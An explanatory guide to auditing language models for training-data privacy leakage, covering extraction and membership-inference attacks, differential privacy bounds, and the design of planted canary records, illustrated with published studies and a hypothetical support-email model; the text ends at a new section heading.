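# Measuring Privacy Leakage in Language Models Before Release

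## What a privacy audit measures and what must be decided first

A privacy audit of a language model tests how much an outsider could learn about the model's training data by using or inspecting the model. Developers usually run it before release, while they still hold the training data and can check an attack's guesses against it. The audit tests whether the model will output passages of its training text, and whether someone can tell from its behaviour that a particular record was in the training data. A developer can also train the model under differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much any one unit of training data can change the result.

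Earlier extraction attacks had mostly targeted small language models in artificial set-ups. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, a large model that OpenAI had trained on web pages and published. They picked 1,800 suspicious passages from its output and found that more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One recovered passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

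In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on when data counts as anonymous. The guidelines cover AI models and call for such tests, but Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that the draft does not specify how to design a test or how far to trust its result. That leaves many decisions to the developer, who has to make most of them before training starts.

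### How training text ends up in a model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If a model gives "Yours" a probability of 0.01 at some point in a letter, and gives "sincerely" a probability of 0.6 after "Yours", the pair has a probability of 0.006. To produce text, the software picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

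Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the training text more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text, so a lower loss means a better prediction. This procedure does not distinguish between learning English and learning one customer's phone number. As Carlini and colleagues noted, the "optimal" solution to the training task is to store the token that follows each prefix in the training set.

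Large language models can memorize passages from their training text even when they show little overfitting, meaning that their average loss on training text is about the same as on text they have not seen. Many people had assumed they would not. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its test loss, yet it had memorized hundreds of passages. The two averages can be close even when the loss on a few training texts is unusually low. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) treats overfitting as sufficient but not necessary for memorization, since models memorize even when developers have removed duplicates from the training text on a massive scale.

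Makhlouf, Marquez and Basyoni (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, compared four kinds of attack and found that data extraction increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. Email signatures create this repetition, since a customer who writes twenty times with the same signature puts the same phone number into the training data twenty times.

A correct output does not prove memorization. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that prints the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which it may have either stored or calculated. To distinguish these cases, they count how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode a text than a second model that represents general knowledge of the language. For a single text, this is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the text to the second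 model's, or zero if the second model predicts the text better. If the second model gave a hypothetical email a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ and the trained model gave it 2⁻³⁴⁰, the trained model would hold 60 bits about that email, compared with about 33 bits in a random ten-digit phone number.

By this measure, the GPT-style models that Morris and colleagues trained could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one weight). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 3.6 gigabytes, though this is an extrapolation because their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. They cite a recent 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on around 7 terabytes of text. Its weights can hold only a small fraction of that text, and Morris and colleagues expect membership inference to be unreliable on the average training text of most modern models.

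That reassurance applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a developer trains a model on a vast general collection of text, much of it public. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task using a much smaller dataset. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, give two reasons to worry more about fine-tuning. Its data is more often private, and large models are least likely to forget the details of the examples they trained on last.

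In a hypothetical example, a company downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 500,000 emails from 60,000 customers to draft replies to support questions. It plans to publish the resulting weights for other firms to use. It will plant 1,000 artificial test records, known as canaries, among the emails and hold back 1,000 similar ones, so it knows for certain which of these records were in the training data. At a kilobyte each, the emails total half a gigabyte, well under the 3.6 gigabytes of capacity given above, so the company cannot rely on the volume of data to protect its customers. The weights may still not store all the emails, because pretraining has already used much of that capacity and a short fine-tuning run may store little.

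The company also can't rely on any audit the open model's developer ran. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that assessing pretraining and adaptation separately can give a misleading impression of privacy, because the connection between the stages affects leakage. The company therefore tests the finished model it plans to publish.

### Extraction and membership inference

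Extraction means getting a model to output training text, word for word or nearly so. Suppose an email in the training data reads "This is Anna Lind, my order still hasn't come, please call me on", followed by her phone number. An attacker types everything up to the number, and the model supplies the right digits.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) use "extraction" only when the user is trying to get the copy, and "regurgitation" when a copy comes out regardless of what the user wanted. In their account, memorization happens during training, so Anna's number is in the model whether or not anyone prompts for it. They also distinguish the model from the system around it. A chat service can check its answers against a list of forbidden text before showing them, but a person who downloads the weights gets the model without those checks.

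Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Here the attacker already has the record. Suppose he has a copy of a complaint that Anna may have sent to the company. He computes the loss on that text under the published model and under the open model the company started from. If the loss falls much more from the open model to the published one on this complaint than on other complaints of the same kind, the complaint was probably in the training data, and so Anna was probably a customer. Records that were in the training data are called members, and comparable records that were not are called non-members.

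Carlini and colleagues call membership inference the least revealing form of attack. The harm may be slight when the training data comes from a shop's support mailbox, but with a clinic's letters, membership alone reveals that someone was a patient. Membership inference also matters to auditors because, as Brännvall and colleagues argue, if nobody can tell a model trained with Anna's emails from one trained without them, no other attack on the model can depend much on her emails. They caution that a real test tries one attack, and a stronger one may succeed where it failed.

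### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy turns the same comparison into a definition. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness. Let D be the training data, and D′ the same data with one unit, for now one email, added or removed. In the form that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

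P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be anything an attacker might look for, such as the set of all models that complete Anna's sentence with her number. Suppose training without her email produces such a model one time in a million, by luck. Ignoring δ for now, training with her email at ε = 1 can produce one at most 2.7 times in a million, because e¹ is about 2.7. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 in a million, or 2.2%.

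Epsilon (ε) also limits how much an observer's belief can change. An observer who thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna's email was in the data can reach at most 2.67% after studying a model trained with ε = 1, and one who starts at 50% can reach about 73%. At ε = 10, the observer who starts at 50% could in principle reach 99.995%, so the guarantee still formally rules out some outcomes, but few that would matter to Anna.

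Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being exposed outright, so the expected number of exposures among n records is nδ. For 500,000 emails, that is five expected exposures when δ is 10⁻⁵ and 0.005 when δ is 10⁻⁸. Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n. They add that the common methods do not fail this catastrophically, because when the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger one does.

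Nobody has settled which ε is small enough. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, offers loose starting points. As Brännvall and colleagues summarise them, values below 1 are reasonable, many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and the upper end of that range does not always protect people in practice. Deep learning developers typically accept values up to 10. Smaller values require more noise during training, which makes the model perform worse. Comparisons between ε values also depend on how D′ is defined. At the same ε, a guarantee that covers replacing one record with another is roughly twice as strong as one that covers adding or removing a record.

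The guarantee does not cover inferences from general patterns. If the emails show that most customers complain about late parcels in December, anyone can use the model to guess that Anna did too. DP does not count this guess as leakage because it would work just as well without her emails in the data.

### Why a proof and an attack give different bounds

A DP guarantee is a proof about the training procedure. It covers every attack, including those not yet invented, and holds whatever the attacker already knows. It therefore sets an upper bound on leakage, if the developer implemented the procedure correctly.

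An attack gives a lower bound on the same quantity. If it flags members much more often than non-members, the model leaks at least that much, unless the difference came from luck or a flaw in the test records. A better attack might find more leakage. If the attack finds nothing, the model may leak very little, or the attack may be poor.

Auditors can convert an attack's success into a lower bound on ε and compare it with the upper bound that differential privacy (DP) guarantees. The two bounds can be far apart because either or both may be loose. The usual proof of the upper bound assumes the worst possible dataset and an attacker who sees the model after every training step, while a real attacker sees only the finished model. A model with a guarantee of ε = 8 may therefore leak far less than 8 would allow, though no general rule gives the amount. If the lower bound is higher than the guaranteed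 value, there is a mistake in the code or the calculation. If the company fine-tunes without DP, it has no upper bound to compare with, and an attack that finds little leakage does not rule out that the model leaks much more.

### Whose data counts as one unit

So far the privacy unit has been one email, but it can also be a sequence of tokens, a document, or everything from one person. This choice determines what a guarantee or test protects and how to interpret every number that follows. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, part of a registry of DP deployments, also distinguishes person-level from user-level protection, because a user is usually but not always one person. For example, a couple may share an address, and a customer may have two.

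A privacy guarantee for a whole user can be much weaker than the guarantee for each record. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case in which each user contributes at most 20 records and the developer trains with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per record. The standard conversion multiplies ε by the number of records k and δ by k·e^(kε), which gives ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for a whole user. A limit that looks respectable for one record is therefore meaningless for a user who contributed 20. Attacks also work better when a user contributes more records, because the faint signals from each record add up to a clearer one.

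*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) concludes that equal protection across users requires a user-level unit, because people contribute different amounts of text. The company follows this advice by treating all the email from one customer as a unit. It keeps at most 20 emails from each customer, which fits its total of 500,000 (about eight per customer on average). However, replies quote earlier messages, and Anna's husband may mention her number in his own email. Removing everything Anna wrote would therefore leave some information about her in the data, and no choice of unit for text fully solves this problem.

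### What the attacker has

An audit also has to assume an attacker, and it should first specify what the attacker can access. The attacker may see only the text that the model writes, or also the probability of each token, as Carlini and colleagues did when they attacked GPT-2 without inspecting its weights. Or the attacker may have the weights themselves. Researchers often call the ends of this range "black-box" and "white-box", but they use the labels inconsistently. For Smith and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows some components of the model, such as its parameters or the distribution of its training data. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, also give the attacker the full training dataset, which they note leaves nothing to infer. Because the labels vary, it is better for an audit report to list what the attacker has.

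Access depends largely on the form of release.

| Form of release | What the attacker gets | What the company can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, with exact token probabilities and unlimited queries | Nothing about copies already made |
| Online service | Text, sometimes token probabilities, within query limits | Tighten the limits, retrain the model or close the service |
| Synthetic text only | A fixed collection of text that the model generated, and no queries | Stop handing it out; existing copies remain |

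Synthetic text exposes the least to an attacker, but a generated email can still contain a real customer's number. If the company trained the generating model under DP, the text has the same guarantee as the model, because nothing anyone does with the output of a DP procedure can weaken the guarantee. This property, called post-processing, applies equally to the weights and to a service that runs on them.

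A service's query limits give less protection than they suggest, because an attacker can open many accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. Those campaigns were meant to train imitations of Anthropic's models, but the same method would work for a privacy attack. An audit that assumes an attacker has only one user's query allowance can therefore underestimate leakage.

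A company that publishes a model's weights has to assume that attackers can obtain exact probabilities, run unlimited queries and inspect the parameters in full. Inspecting the parameters may add little to membership inference, because the best-established attacks use only a model's outputs, and in an idealised analysis the best attack needs only the loss on the record. But researchers have reconstructed a significant part of the training data of some classifiers from their parameters, so a membership test does not cover everything that published weights expose.

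The company must also decide how much prior knowledge to assume the attacker has. To extract Anna's number, he needs the start of her email or a good guess at it. To test for membership, he needs the whole record, and he does much better if he also has similar emails, from which he can learn how a model behaves on text it has not trained on. Because the company is publishing its model, it has to consider anyone, including a former employee with an old mailbox. If it were giving the model to one partner under contract, it could assess what that partner knows. The company assumes an attacker who has a large stock of comparable support emails and, for some customers, the full text of a message.

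### Why published weights are the hardest case

If someone publishes a stronger attack two years after a model's release, the operator of a hosted service can restrict queries, retrain the model or shut it down, although anyone who saved the old answers can still apply the new attack to them. A company that released the weights can't do any of this to the copies others have downloaded. If Anna asks it to erase her data, it can delete her emails and train a new model without them, but the old model will still be on other people's disks. Sharing the weights with a few trusted recipients is only somewhat safer, because the weights can still leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023.

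A developer can allow for future attacks by testing against a better-informed attacker than it expects to face. Brännvall and colleagues caution that this margin may cover an attacker with more knowledge or computing power, but not one with a better method. Only a formal guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, and the developer can obtain one only by building it into the training run. For the same run, the developer also has to leave the held-back records out of the training data and include the planted ones.

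## Planting test records before training

A developer has to plant canaries before running any other test, because it is impossible to add them to the model's training data once training has finished. The developer can still run new attacks on the model after that point.

Canaries also avoid a problem with real records. Suppose the company compared the emails it trained on with emails that arrived afterwards. The model might predict the older ones better because the newer ones mention new products. With canaries, a random draw decides which records go into the training data. If the model predicts one group better than the other by more than luck would explain, the cause is the training. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, liken this to a randomised controlled trial of a drug.

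### The procedure

In the hypothetical example, the company would work through these steps (all figures are invented):

1. Generate all the records in the same way. The company makes 2,000 fake customer emails, each with an invented name and a random ten-digit order number. It avoids random phone numbers, which might belong to someone.
2. Assign them at random. The company pairs the emails up and flips a coin within each pair, which sends 1,000 into the training data and holds 1,000 back.
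3. Choose how many copies of each planted email to insert, and spread them through the training data.
4. Train the model with the usual settings.
5. Compute the same score, such as the loss, for all 2,000 emails and compare the two groups.

If some of the held-back emails end up in the training data, perhaps through a shared folder, they are still counted as non-members even though the model has trained on them, so the audit understates the leakage.

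Auditors used to train a model many times, sometimes thousands, randomly including or leaving out a single canary each time. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, call this prohibitively expensive at large scale. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed the one-run audit, in which the auditor uses many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. In a later variant, which *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes, the auditor divides the canaries into small sets and trains on one from each, and the attacker has to guess which. The company's pairs are sets of this kind, with two canaries in each.

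In both versions the attacker may abstain on canaries whose scores are unclear. The lower bound on ε is then calculated from the number of guesses and the number that were right, as *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) explains. The number of guesses also limits how high that bound can be. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues planted half of 1,000 canaries and made 100 guesses. Even if all 100 had been right, they could have concluded only that ε was at least 2.99, at 99% confidence.

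One-run audits generally give weaker bounds than audits that use repeated training. Dagréou and colleagues attribute this partly to interference between canaries. If a planted canary resembles a held-back one, training on the first also lowers the loss on the second, which shrinks the gap between the groups. They reduced the problem by optimising each canary to leave a clear trace while having little effect on the others, but they tested this only on image classifiers. For emails, a simple precaution is to vary the canaries' wording and subject matter, not just the name and number in one sentence.

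### Exposure, the original measure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced canaries as a test for language models in *The Secret Sharer*. In an early experiment, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network on the result. It had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole dataset. When they typed "My social security number is 078", the network completed the number.

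To measure such effects they defined exposure. The auditor lists every secret that could have gone into the canary, ranks the candidates by the probability that the trained model gives them, and looks up the rank of the one that was actually planted:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

Suppose the secret is a four-digit code, so there are 10,000 candidates. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, the highest possible. If it ranks tenth, the exposure is about 10, and if it ranks 5,000th, the exposure is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need if they tried the codes in the model's order.

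A secret that the model has not memorized can rank anywhere in the list. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, points out that a rank in the middle gives an exposure of about 1. The average over many unmemorized canaries is higher, about 1.44, because a few rank near the top by luck. An average exposure of 1.5 is therefore not a sign of leakage.

Exposure values are comparable only when the candidate lists are the same size. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) ranks each planted network address or device name against 100 similar ones, so the maximum exposure is about 6.7. An exposure of 6 is close to that maximum, but among 10,000 codes it would mean a rank of about 156. Ranking first doesn't guarantee that the model will output the secret, because the first digit of the right code may be less likely than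 another digit even if the whole code is the most likely.

Google used the method to limit leakage from Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish sentences and was trained on millions of users' emails. Many newer audits instead report how well an attack distinguishes planted canaries from those left out of training, but exposure remains in use. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used it to test how much a canary's exposure score depends on the auditor's choices.

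### How many copies, and where

The first of these decisions is how many copies of each record to plant. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to rewrite emails, and planted four-digit codes in the training data. Codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 4. When codes appeared sixteen times, exposure reached its maximum and the model often produced them exactly.

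Exposure also depended on when the copies appeared in training. Moving the same eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. That run used a constant learning rate, the setting that determines how much each step changes the weights. Many developers reduce the learning rate during training, which can reverse the effect. When the rate fell over time in a run with the larger GPT-OSS-20B, early copies had a median exposure of 8.76 and late ones only 1.32. Spreading the copies evenly through training avoids both extremes.

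The third influence is how often the other canaries in the same run appear. In another GPT-OSS-20B experiment, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but this rose to the maximum of 13.3 when other canaries in the run appeared more often. If an auditor mixed canaries with one, four and sixteen copies in a single run to find out how much repetition is safe, the readings for each count would depend on the others. It is safer to use one count per run and to treat any threshold as specific to that run.

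*Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) notes that repeating a canary makes it easier to detect, but that the result then concerns a group of records. An auditor therefore can't use it directly as a lower bound on ε for one record. This is less of a problem for the company, because its privacy unit is everything from one customer. It inserts eight identical copies of each planted email, the same as the average number of emails per real customer, and treats them as the mail of one fake customer. This adds 8,000 records to the 500,000 emails, about 1.6% of the total (invented figures). The measured leakage then applies to text that a customer repeats in every message, such as a signature, and will probably be too high for something a customer wrote once.

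### Which canaries leave the clearest trace

For years developers built canaries mostly from random tokens and reported low memorization because their models memorized few of them. Meanwhile, other researchers were extracting real training text from similar models. Panda and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the choice of records, since people who extract text look for whatever is easiest to extract, while random canaries are not necessarily easy to memorize.

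They tested alternatives on ten models. Each canary consisted of an ordinary passage followed by one secret token. They chose the secret in five ways:

- at random;
- from the rarest tokens in the training data;
- so that it formed a rare pair with the token before it;
- as the token that the model itself considered least likely;
- as a completely new token, added to the model's vocabulary for the purpose.

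The attack, the simplest available, flagged a canary as a member if its loss was below a threshold. Panda and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of non-members were wrongly flagged (the false positive rate, or FPR) and reported the share of members correctly flagged (the true positive rate, or TPR). Random guessing at the same FPR would give a TPR of 1%.

| Model | Random token | Rare token | Rare pair | Model's least likely | New token |
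|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 7.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.8% | 22.0% | 25.8% | 18.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 39.2% | 28.2% |

An auditor who used test records with random tokens on the smallest Qwen model would have identified 4% of the members and might have concluded that the model leaked little. The same attack identified half of the members when the records used new tokens. On Llama, however, new tokens did worst. Rare pairs beat random tokens on all ten models, though sometimes only by a little, so they look like the safer choice for an auditor who can't try several designs.

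These rates come from runs in which only the secret token counted towards the loss. When Panda and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on the whole text, as developers do in pretraining, the test caught 13.2% of canaries with new tokens and 0.8% of those with random ones. The hypothetical company trains on every word of its emails, so it should expect single-token canaries to give rates closer to those from whole-text training.

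The better designs also helped with models trained under differential privacy. Panda and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a guarantee of ε = 4 in four set-ups. At 95% confidence, new tokens gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.97, while random tokens gave 0.09. They describe this as the first non-trivial audit of a language model by an attacker who sees only the final model's token probabilities. But the model saw each canary about 100 times, and when they cut this to about once, the lower bound fell to zero.

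### Canaries that a language model writes

A fine-tuned model often has less capacity to memorize than is assumed in these experiments. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, argues that LoRA may be unable to learn text as strange as a string of random tokens. It proposes having a language model write the canaries at a high temperature.

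Temperature is a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely when a model generates text. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. Mitchell and colleagues prompted Google's Gemma 3 to write an internal email from a large American energy company around the year 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, it produced a plausible message about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, the email began in business English and then broke down into fragments, and at 3 it was mostly a jumble of scripts.

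The prompt describes only the general type of email, so the canaries contain nothing from the private data. Auditors can read them freely and repeat them without duplicating real people's writing.

The main experiment fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, with 12 billion parameters, on about 466,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose mail a US regulator made public. It used LoRA with rank 64 and one pass through the data. For each design the team made 6,000 canaries, inserted a random 3,000 and held out the other 3,000. In separate runs they inserted each canary 1, 3, 10 or 30 times. They compared the generated emails with:

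- 60 random tokens;
- real Enron emails that they had kept out of training;
- emails with a real beginning and a generated continuation;
- a rare pair of tokens repeated 30 times;
- a template filled with a fake name, age, address, job and phone number.

For membership inference, each canary c received a score that compares the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one:

s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | pretrained model)

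Subtracting the second term corrects for text that is easy to predict anyway. In an invented example, a canary whose log-probability rises from −240 to −180 during fine-tuning scores 60. Planted canaries should score higher than held-out ones. The team summarised the gap as μ, the distance between two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as the two sets of scores. A μ of 0 means the attack does no better than guessing, and the highest value their set-up could produce was 7.17. Stronger scores, such as LiRA, require training additional models.

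The other test was reconstruction. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary, let it continue with the most likely token at each step, and compared the next ten tokens with the real ones. They counted a success if the two differed by at most d insertions, deletions or substitutions, with d from 0 to 5. Some endings are easy to guess without memorization, so the team subtracted the number of successes on held-out canaries from the number on planted ones and called the difference the lift. To use invented figures, if the model completed 900 planted canaries and 40 held-out ones, the lift would be 860.

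The best type of canary depended on the test. For membership inference, canaries sampled at high temperatures worked best, and at the highest temperatures the attack perfectly separated canaries in the training data from those left out. Random tokens gave a weak membership signal unless the team planted 30 copies. For reconstruction, readable emails sampled at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 worked better than every other type of canary, which makes sense because the attack succeeds only if the right token is the likeliest at every step.

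Further runs on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, with ten copies of each canary, supported the explanation that LoRA limits what a model can memorize. At rank 4, the best canaries were ordinary emails generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0. The best temperature was 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. When the team trained all the weights, the random tokens and every canary generated at a temperature above 1 reached the maximum score. An auditor therefore has to match the canaries to the training method. The same emails may still work on related models, because canaries that the 1B model wrote at temperature 2 also gave perfect separation on the 12B model.

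The design of the test records could determine whether an audit found worrying leakage. In one series, the team planted one copy of each record and trained the 1B model with so little differential privacy noise that it gave no meaningful guarantee. They treated a μ above 1.35 as worrying, which corresponds to correctly identifying 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. Only the generated emails exceeded that threshold, so an auditor using any of the older designs would have found nothing worrying in that run.

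### Auditing synthetic text through a second model

Some companies publish text generated by a fine-tuned model but keep the model private. To audit such a release, Mitchell and colleagues had the fine-tuned 12B model write 100,000 emails. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on those emails, then computed the same membership score on this second model. A canary that never appears in the synthetic text may still slightly change which words and topics appear there. Training on the whole collection adds up these small changes.

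An earlier method counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the synthetic text and checks whether a canary's pairs are unusually frequent. The table compares the two methods for canaries with ten copies each.

| Canary | μ, pair counts | μ, second model | TPR at 1% FPR, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Generated, temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
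| Generated, temperature 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 24.3% |
| Real beginning, generated continuation | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17.2% |
| Real Enron email | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |

The second model detected a third of the planted temperature-2 canaries at a false positive rate of 1%. It could also reconstruct some canaries, most successfully those with a temperature of 0.8. An auditor who counted pairs instead would have concluded that the synthetic emails were almost harmless. With three copies of each canary rather than ten, the detection rate at the same false positive rate was below 3% for every design tested.

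Attacks on the fine-tuned model were much stronger than attacks on its synthetic text, so withholding the weights gave substantial protection. This comparison covers only one dataset and one size of synthetic collection, and a larger collection might reveal more.

### Realistic or extreme canaries

An extreme canary, such as a new token or an email sampled at temperature 3, tests how badly the training procedure can leak. This suits a developer checking a DP guarantee, which has to hold for every possible record. The test is less informative about Anna's risk, because her emails contain no invented tokens. A realistic canary is more like her emails, and Mitchell and colleagues note that it may do more to reassure people that data like theirs is safe. But if real customers have written emails odder than any canary, the audit will miss the emails most at risk.

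The company uses a temperature of 1.5, which was among the best for reconstruction in the Google study. Only higher temperatures did better at membership inference. The software draws each order number at random and inserts it afterwards, because a number the model could work out from the rest of the email would be a poor test of memory.

Canaries also have to survive data cleaning. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) warns that someone who inspects the data could recognise canaries and remove them, making the audit useless. In that study's data, canaries could be identified by length alone, because they had 64 letters of DNA code and real sequences had 256. A company that audits itself has no reason to remove canaries on purpose, but its filters might discard those that contain garbled text or repeated emails. Inserting canaries after cleaning prevents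 this, but repeated canaries then skip the step that removes some repetition from the real data, so the audit may overstate the risk. Either way, the company should count the planted copies in the final training file.

### What canaries cost

Every canary displaces real data from training. In the Google study's main runs, ten copies each of 3,000 canaries replaced 6.4% of the emails. Mitchell and colleagues found that high numbers of copies at temperatures of 2 and above could worsen the model's predictions on ordinary held-out emails. The synthetic text also resembled real Enron mail somewhat less, though the loss was smaller than with random tokens. The team used many canaries to get clear statistics and expects a commercial developer to use fewer.

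Panda and colleagues measured how much canaries harmed the model by the change in its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. New-token canaries raised perplexity from 16.1 to 16.7 without differential privacy and from 22.5 to 23.3 with a guarantee of ε = 4. In the runs with differential privacy, random tokens and rare pairs had almost no effect, so part of the increase was a tradeoff for the stronger signal from new tokens. A developer can delete new tokens from the vocabulary after the audit, which isn't possible with canaries made of ordinary words.

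Alternatively, the company can train two models with the same settings, plant canaries in only one, and release the other. The released model then contains no canaries, but the company pays for a second run and audits a model it will not publish. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting the canaries in the run that produces the final model. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for the hypothetical company, where canaries make up 1.6% of the records.

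Some developers of much larger models have accepted it too. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, in the pretraining data, repeating each 1 to 128 times. *Hubble* (2025) presents a set of models made for research on memorization. Their developers inserted texts that imitate private, copyrighted and test material, and published the number of copies of each, so other researchers can use the models without planting texts themselves.

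### If nobody planted anything

A developer auditing a model it has already trained may be able to use existing records in the training data that work almost like canaries. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use random strings that occur in ordinary web text, such as cryptocurrency wallet addresses, shortened web links and hashes (fixed-length codes that software computes from files). Because the rules for producing these strings are public, an auditor can generate any number of similar ones that were never in the data. If the model ranks the real strings above their look-alikes more often than chance would predict, it has memorized some of its training data.

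Rossi and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B, an open model with known training data. They measured the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. The best attacks reached about 0.72 on strings of code from GitHub but barely beat guessing on strings from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Attacks that reveal little about any one string can still identify a whole collection. When the team combined several attacks over 100 strings at a time, they correctly recognised every part of the training data that they tested and raised no false alarms on data that the models had not trained on.

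The method requires the real strings to be random and the look-alikes to follow exactly the same rules. When Rossi and colleagues generated look-alikes that differed from the original format, for example in capitalization, the test produced false positives. The random codes in password-reset links in the company's emails would qualify, but order numbers that count upwards would not, because a model can learn which ones are plausible. The auditor also has to know which strings were in the training data, and the result is better evidence about random codes than about sentences a customer wrote.

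If the data contains no suitable strings, the auditor can compare ordinary records known to be in the training data with others known not to be. Cebere and colleagues call this a zero-run audit because it requires no new training. Without random assignment, however, the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. Cebere and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned nothing from its data. If the training records are books from before 2020 and the others are books from after 2023, an attacker can still tell them apart by their vocabulary, and a naive audit would count this as leakage from the model.

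Their remedy is to estimate each record's propensity score, the probability that it is a member given its text alone. A separate classifier makes this estimate without access to the audited model. The audit then randomly discards some of the attacker's guesses, discarding more for records whose membership is easier to predict from the text. In the version that yields a bound on μ, a guess on a record with a propensity of 0.5 always counts. A guess counts a quarter of the time at a propensity of 0.8 and about 1% of the time at 0.99.

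Cebere and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with generated passages as non-members. Late in training, the uncorrected audit put μ at 1.86 or more. After correction, the lower bound was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the classifier. The uncorrected figure is not a valid lower bound, because the attack could also exploit differences between real and generated text. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much those differences contributed, because the corrected bound is conservative by design.

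The correction fails if the two groups hardly overlap. Other researchers had used Enron emails as members and a collection of spam as non-members. Classifiers could distinguish the two from the text alone with an AUC of about 0.98, and the corrected lower bound dropped to zero. The model may still have leaked data, but this comparison could not show it. The method also requires reliable labels and independent records. If the classifier misses a difference between the groups, the audit will count that difference as leakage, and no test can prove that the classifier has found every difference.

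A developer can avoid most of this by setting aside a random sample of real records before training, even if it plants no canaries. If the records are emails, it should keep each customer's emails together and each thread intact when choosing what to hold back. If a reply in the training data, planted or real, quotes a held-back message in full, the model has seen that message's text, so the message can hardly count as a non-member. Cebere and colleagues warn that such near-copies can make measured leakage low even when a model has memorized a lot.

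## Testing how much training text can be extracted

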